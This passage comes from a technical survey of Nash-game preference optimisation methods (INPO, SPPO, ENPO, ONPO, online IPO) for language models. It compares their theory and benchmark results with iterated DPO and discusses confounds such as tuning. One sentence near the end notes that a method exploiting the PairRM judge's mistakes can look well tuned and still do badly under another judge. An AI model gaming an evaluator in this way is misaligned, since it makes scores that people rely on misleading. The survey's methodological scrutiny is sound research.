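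The errors add up in log-probability on the rival's responses, which total variation doesn't control. A fitted policy could be within 0.01 of its target in total variation and still give zero probability to a response that should have had 0.005, which makes e_t infinite for a rival that uses that response. The last term also multiplies the average e_t by η, which is large when the other terms are small. At η = 5, keeping the last term below 0.05 requires an average e_t below 0.01.

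This is why REBEL's guarantee for the game needs training pairs that cover every possible rival. The INPO theorems avoid the issue by assuming exact updates, and the paper leaves the finite-sample analysis to future work.

### Responses the policy never samples

A policy can also fail because it never samples the responses that would beat it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* constructs a worst-case game for INPO in which this happens. The game has three responses, where a always beats b, b always beats c, and a and c are evenly matched. The reference model assigns probability e^(−1/(4τ)) to each of a and c, and the rest to b. At τ = 0.05, a and c each have a probability of 0.7%.

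INPO starts from the reference model, so nearly all its pairs compare b with itself. The two log-ratios in such a pair are identical, so the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. Until a or c is sampled, the reference model remains a minimiser of the loss in every round. If INPO draws n pairs per round, the probability of sampling a or c in rounds 0 to T is at most 4n(T + 1)·e^(−1/(4τ)).

At τ = 0.05, a policy that always wrote the missing response, a, would beat the reference model more than 99% of the time. Its penalty would be τ·log(1/probability), which is exactly 1/4, so its payoff would be about 0.74, compared with 0.5 at equilibrium. A smaller τ allows the useful response to be exponentially rarer for the same penalty, which is where the exponential comes from.

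Exact updates avoid this failure because they raise the probability of *a* even if it has never been sampled. INPO's 1/T guarantee holds in this game too, so the failure comes entirely from sampling. It isn't specific to games, since the construction adapts an earlier one by Xie and colleagues for iterative DPO with a Bradley-Terry reward.

ENPO relies on its explorer policy to find such gaps. It chooses the explorer by looking for responses on which the new policy and some alternative policy disagree, but which the existing pairs barely constrain. It also keeps the next policy close to the current one by adding a supervised term on the current policy's samples to its squared loss.

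In the three-response game, pairs in which both responses are b give no information about how a compares with b. An alternative policy that favours a would therefore differ from the current one and still be consistent with all the data, so the explorer would start to sample a.

With these additions, the regret grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and has no exponential dependence on 1/τ. But round t needs on the order of t³ comparisons, and choosing the explorer requires a search over all policies. A second version, BENPO, reduces the regret to order log T but has to learn a preference model and solve a minimax problem in each round.

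Neither version is practical for a language model, so the experiments use a simplified one, DENPO, which replaces the search with a surrogate that takes little compute. The table compares DENPO with INPO after three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with scores averaged over three training runs. Before training, the model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge) and 36.4% on Arena-Hard.

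| η | τ | AlpacaEval, INPO | AlpacaEval, DENPO | Arena-Hard, INPO | Arena-Hard, DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| 0.0038 | 0.0025 | 44.2 | 45.5 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0013 | 39.6 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 51.4 |
| 0.0009 | 0.0006 | 26.8 | 47.9 | 17.7 | 55.1 |

INPO gets worse as η and τ shrink, while DENPO holds steady or improves. INPO's decline looks more like the result of steps that were too large than of too few samples, although in theory INPO should need the most samples when τ is small. In the three-response game, INPO fails by staying at the reference model, but here, with the smallest coefficients, it ended up worse than the model it started from.

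DENPO's supervised term, which keeps the policy close to the previous one, could prevent that without any exploration. The comparison changes the supervised term, the explorer and the way of estimating win rates at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. At the largest η in the table, where INPO was stable, the two methods performed about equally well.

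## Do the game-derived losses beat iterated DPO?

The convergence theorems do not cover runs of three to six rounds, so the practical case for these methods depends on benchmarks. Most published comparisons favour them over iterated DPO, which repeatedly samples from the current policy, labels pairs and trains with the DPO loss. Their length-controlled leads on AlpacaEval 2.0 range from about 1 to 20 points. But the comparisons rarely change only the loss, so it is hard to tell what produces the lead. They also date mostly from 2024 and 2025 and use small models that newer ones have overtaken, so only the differences between methods are still useful.

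### Online IPO on summaries

The comparison with the most even tuning is the summarisation experiment in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. A 770-million-parameter policy was trained using a 3-billion-parameter preference model, and Google's PaLM 2 judged the summaries. Calandriello and colleagues tried the same five values of τ for online IPO, online DPO and SLiC (a variant with a hinge loss). For Nash-MD and IPO-MD, they also tried two values of β. They chose each method's settings by its win rate against one fixed model, then trained each method with three random seeds. They compared every two methods across all nine pairings of seeds, using 2,000 prompts per pairing.

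| Opponent | Online IPO's win rate | Standard deviation over pairings |
|---|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5 | 2.4 |
| Online DPO | 60.8 | 3.8 |
| SLiC | 60.8 | 2.5 |
| Nash-MD | 62.1 | 3.0 |
| Policy gradient on a learned reward | 79.1 | 1.2 |

Online DPO was tuned just as thoroughly, so this is fairly good evidence that the squared loss worked better than the logistic loss on this task. The two behaved very similarly at small τ, but IPO's score fell much faster as τ grew.

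The experiment is weaker evidence for the game, because an equally large gap appeared between two methods that both aim at a Nash policy. At the same τ and β, Nash-MD has exactly the same fixed point as IPO-MD, yet IPO-MD beat it 60.8% of the time, the same margin by which online IPO beat DPO. The chosen settings may have differed, but it is also plausible that IPO-MD learned faster because it updates both responses in each pair.

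There is also no cycle among the six methods. A Bradley-Terry model, which gives each method a single score, nearly reproduces the results. Online IPO beat DPO 60.8% of the time, and DPO beat the policy gradient 72.7% of the time. From those two rates, the model predicts that online IPO beats the policy gradient 80.5% of the time, and the measured figure was 79.1%. These totals can be explained without a game, although averages over prompts can hide cycles on individual prompts.

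### SPPO and two runs of DPO

Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with iterated DPO and iterated IPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct. All three used PairRM as the oracle and trained on the best and worst of five responses. The table also includes a public model that the company Snorkel trained with three rounds of DPO, using the same starting model and oracle.

| Model | Length-controlled | Raw | Length in characters |
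|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81 | 20.44 | 1,723 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78 | 20.77 | 1,693 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06 | 22.47 | 2,760 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 23.51 | 1,855 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 |
| Snorkel's DPO | 26.39 | 30.22 | 2,736 |

After one round, SPPO and DPO have length-controlled win rates within about a point of each other. SPPO's lead grows to 6.2 points by the third round, partly because DPO gets worse after the second.

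The DPO run by Wu and colleagues seems to have been a weak baseline. Snorkel's model, also trained with DPO, scored 4.1 points higher. SPPO led Snorkel's model by about half as much, 2.1 points, or 0.8 on the raw measure. When the untrained model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and PairRM picked one, it scored 22.45%, slightly more than Wu and colleagues' DPO model after three rounds. SPPO did beat Snorkel's model on Arena-Hard, with 23.3% against 20.7%, but they were level on MT-Bench (7.59 and 7.58).

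### INPO's larger lead

In the INPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues started from a Llama-3-8B model trained to follow instructions but not on preferences. They used two oracles, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a preference model that compares two responses directly. The rows with τ = 0 are the ablation without the reference anchor.

| Method | Oracle | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
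|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterated DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| INPO, τ = 0 | Reward model | 35.4 | 33.6 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| Iterated DPO | Preference model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO, τ = 0 | Preference model | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

With the preference model, INPO beat iterated DPO by 14.1 points on AlpacaEval and 8.2 on Arena-Hard. These gaps are far too large to be explained by the limited number of test prompts. SPPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval but not on Arena-Hard.

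The lead over iterated DPO was smaller when training started from a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, iterated DPO scored 35.4%, SPPO 39.2% and INPO 41.8%. INPO led iterated DPO by 6.4 points there and by 5.4 points on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model had less room to improve because Meta had already trained it on preferences.

The methods differ less on academic benchmarks. With the first starting model, the average over six tests rose from 55.5 to 58.8 with DPO, 59.5 with SPPO and 60.0 with INPO. Nearly all of INPO's advantage over DPO came from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether it repeats common falsehoods. All three methods scored 63.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the averages were between 57.2 and 57.9, compared with 57.8 before training, and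 all three methods lowered the IFEval score by at least 4 points.

On Mistral models, SPPO preserved accuracy on school mathematics better than the other methods. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, GSM8K accuracy was 41.9% before training and 42.7% after SPPO. It was 37.5% after IPO, 36.8% for Snorkel's DPO model and 32.3% for the DPO model that Wu and colleagues trained. In the ONPO experiments by Zhang and colleagues, on a later Mistral model, SPPO kept the original accuracy of about 50%, while DPO, INPO and ONPO lost between 2 and 4 points. SPPO is the only one of these methods with a separate target for each response. The pattern did not hold on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where SPPO lost 1.6 points and INPO gained slightly.

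### Later methods, and scores that change between papers

ONPO, the optimistic variant, increased the lead over iterated DPO on AlpacaEval. Starting from the same Llama-3-8B model as INPO, it scored 48.6%, against 44.2% for INPO, 38.5% for SPPO and 28.3% for iterated DPO. On Arena-Hard it scored 36.4%, slightly below INPO's 37.0%. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the starting model, the AlpacaEval scores were 42.8% for ONPO, 35.3% for INPO, 33.1% for SPPO and 32.0% for iterated DPO, so SPPO beat DPO by only about a point. Zhang and colleagues connect ONPO's gains to its tighter bound on the duality gap, but that bound does not cover the experiments, which used much larger steps and kept only the latest policy. ONPO also trains twice on every batch, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the forecast from that of the extra training.

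*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* also reports consistent gains over earlier game-based methods on instruction-following benchmarks, including tests with varied annotators. Its framework can use the size of a reward difference as well as which response won. When a version does so, its higher score may come from that extra information rather than from having more players. Chen and colleagues also found that S-SPPO beat SPPO, but both are game-based methods, so the result helps little in comparing them with DPO.

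In *RSPO*, adding a tuned penalty to SPPO raised its score on Mistral from 28.5% to 35.4%, a larger change than the one from iterated DPO to SPPO. *RSPO* took its DPO scores from the SPPO paper and did not add the same tuned penalty to DPO. It also lists SimPO, an offline contrastive method that has no reference model and is not derived from a game, at 32.1%, 3.6 points above SPPO without the penalty.

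Comparing scores across papers is risky because the same method can get very different results.

| Method | Starting model | Two published scores | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated DPO | Llama-3-8B, supervised | 28.5 and 28.3 | Training runs by overlapping teams |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, supervised | 42.6 and 44.2 | Training runs by overlapping teams |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B, supervised | 32.8 and 38.5 | Training runs by overlapping teams |
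| Iterated DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.3 and 26.4 | Training runs by different teams |
| SPPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.8 and 44.8 | Only the evaluation |

The most troubling discrepancy is in the last row, where Wu and colleagues measured 38.8% for their final Llama model and Chen and colleagues measured 44.8% for the released version of it. A newer method could therefore appear 6 points better than SPPO merely because it was compared with the score in the original SPPO paper. For the supervised Llama model, SPPO's score changed by 5.7 points between the INPO and ONPO experiments, more than its 4.3-point lead over DPO in the INPO experiments.

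### A lead without cycles

The main argument for using a game is that it can handle cyclic preferences. In experiments with a Bradley-Terry reward model, INPO beat iterated DPO by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard. That reward model rules out cycles because the response with the higher score always wins, so better handling of cycles does not explain this lead.

Comparing the two oracles tests more directly whether INPO's advantage came from representing general preferences. If it did, switching from the reward model to the preference model should help INPO more than DPO. On AlpacaEval, the switch added 5.0 points to INPO and 0.2 to DPO, as expected. On Arena-Hard, it added 3.1 to INPO and 5.4 to DPO, so INPO's lead there was larger with the reward model, which cannot represent cyclic preferences.

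Zhang and colleagues take the higher scores with the preference model as a sign that general preferences matter. But the preference model also agreed with known preferences more often than the reward model did on RewardBench, and a more accurate model can help any method, including DPO.

When preferences follow a reward, the game still changes the goal in theory, because win rates limit how far apart two log-ratios can be. But that limit is 1/τ, or about 600 at the τ used in the experiments, so it could hardly have restrained a short training run.

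### What else could explain it

The evidence on whether squared loss beats logistic loss is inconsistent. Online IPO, which uses a squared loss, clearly beat DPO on summaries, and INPO beat it by a wide margin. In the SPPO experiments, however, iterated IPO ended 2.2 points below DPO. As Wu and colleagues describe it, iterated IPO fits log-ratios relative to the current policy, which makes its loss the same as INPO's at τ = 0. In the INPO experiments, INPO with τ = 0 beat DPO by 7.1 points with one oracle and 13.1 with the other. The starting models, oracles and coefficients all differed, so at least one of these must matter more than the shape of the loss.

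Near the start of training, the INPO and DPO losses do almost the same thing, pushing every winner up relative to its loser with equal force, but that force fades at different rates. With INPO's target lead of 100, a pair still gets 90% of the initial push when its lead reaches 10, and 80% when it reaches 20. With DPO at a typical coefficient of 0.1, those figures are 54% and 24%. INPO may therefore have done better simply because it kept training harder on pairs it had already separated. DPO with a coefficient of 0.01 would behave much more like INPO, keeping 90% of its push at a lead of 20. This explanation fits the similarity of online IPO and online DPO at small τ, but none of the INPO comparisons tests it.

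Removing INPO's reference anchor lowered its AlpacaEval score by at most 2.2 points, so the anchor leaves most of INPO's lead over DPO unexplained. Zhang and colleagues describe their DPO baseline as also penalizing moves away from the reference model, and ONPO beat INPO on AlpacaEval without such a penalty. The anchor to the current policy could matter more, but the ablation doesn't test it because both versions keep it.

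**Pair selection** is unlikely to explain INPO's lead over DPO, because both followed the same published recipe of choosing the best and worst of eight responses. It could explain some of INPO's lead over SPPO. SPPO's published code uses the best and worst of five, which gives a narrower gap on average, and INPO's tournament filters out some doubtful pairs.

Zhang and colleagues searched five values of η for INPO but report no similar search for DPO or SPPO, which they ran with other groups' published code and settings. This could matter a great deal, because in the DENPO experiments the choice of coefficients changed INPO's AlpacaEval score by 19 points, more than its lead over DPO in any of these comparisons. Wu and colleagues tuned DPO and IPO as well as SPPO, but they used PairRM scores to choose the settings. A method that exploits PairRM's mistakes can look well tuned on those scores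 and still do badly when GPT-4 is the judge.

Of the possible explanations, tuning and the coefficient fit the most results, including the lead with a Bradley-Terry oracle and the opposite outcomes for nearly identical squared losses. Both remain hypotheses until someone tunes DPO with an equally wide search on the same pairs.

### A comparison by outsiders

Each comparison above comes from developers of one of the methods compared. Tsai and colleagues, who had no method of their own, ran SPPO and online DPO as baselines in their 2026 replication of DNO, and both methods produced models that performed worse than the starting model.

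| Model | Length-controlled, against GPT-4o | Raw, against GPT-4o | Length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before training | 31.71 | 35.51 | 49.64 |
| SPPO | 31.28 | 34.22 | 45.85 |
| Online DPO | 29.92 | 32.55 | 42.21 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.02 | 37.58 | 66.40 |

SPPO scored less than two points higher than online DPO against GPT-4o, and each result comes from a single run. Tsai and colleagues tried only two learning rates and draw no conclusions about either method. They also trained small added matrices (LoRA adapters) instead of all the model's weights, so settings from the original papers might not have carried over.

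The poor results show how easily a light search can leave a method below its own starting point. A developer who ran a rival's method that way would report a large win over it. The much higher score for their DNO run doesn't settle the question either, because DNO-Prct trains with the DPO loss and also learned from GPT-4o's answers.

### Measuring the game itself

AlpacaEval measures how often a model beats one fixed opponent, while the theory concerns the opponent that is hardest to beat. The published comparisons of online IPO, SPPO, INPO and ONPO report win rates and benchmark scores rather than duality gaps. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* defines a duality gap for many players, but its main claims also rest on benchmarks.

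If any rival beats a policy with probability p, the policy's duality gap in the game without a penalty is at least 2p − 1, so head-to-head results give a lower limit on the gap. With PaLM 2 as the oracle, the summarisation results imply a gap of at least 0.22 for online DPO and 0.24 for Nash-MD. None of the tested rivals beat online IPO, which is why Calandriello and colleagues call online IPO and IPO-MD closer to a Nash optimum. But online IPO faced only five rivals, and none of them had trained specifically to beat it.

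The SPPO experiments include a similar comparison using PairRM, the oracle that defined the game during training. Wu and colleagues found that SPPO and IPO both beat DPO in every round when scored by PairRM, which is some evidence that the two squared losses produced better policies for this game. In the last round, IPO also beat SPPO, probably because it wrote longer answers. SPPO was therefore not at equilibrium, even though it had the best AlpacaEval score of the three.

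These studies also do not establish that their oracles were cyclic on the responses used for training. PairRM and INPO's preference model can both represent cycles, but that does not show how often cycles occur. Swamy and colleagues tested a game with known cycles, but not on a language model. Checking for cycles in SPPO would take little extra computation, because its training procedure already compares every pair among the five responses to each prompt. Those ten comparisons cover ten groups of three responses, and counting the cycles among them would show how often the game formulation could have offered an advantage.
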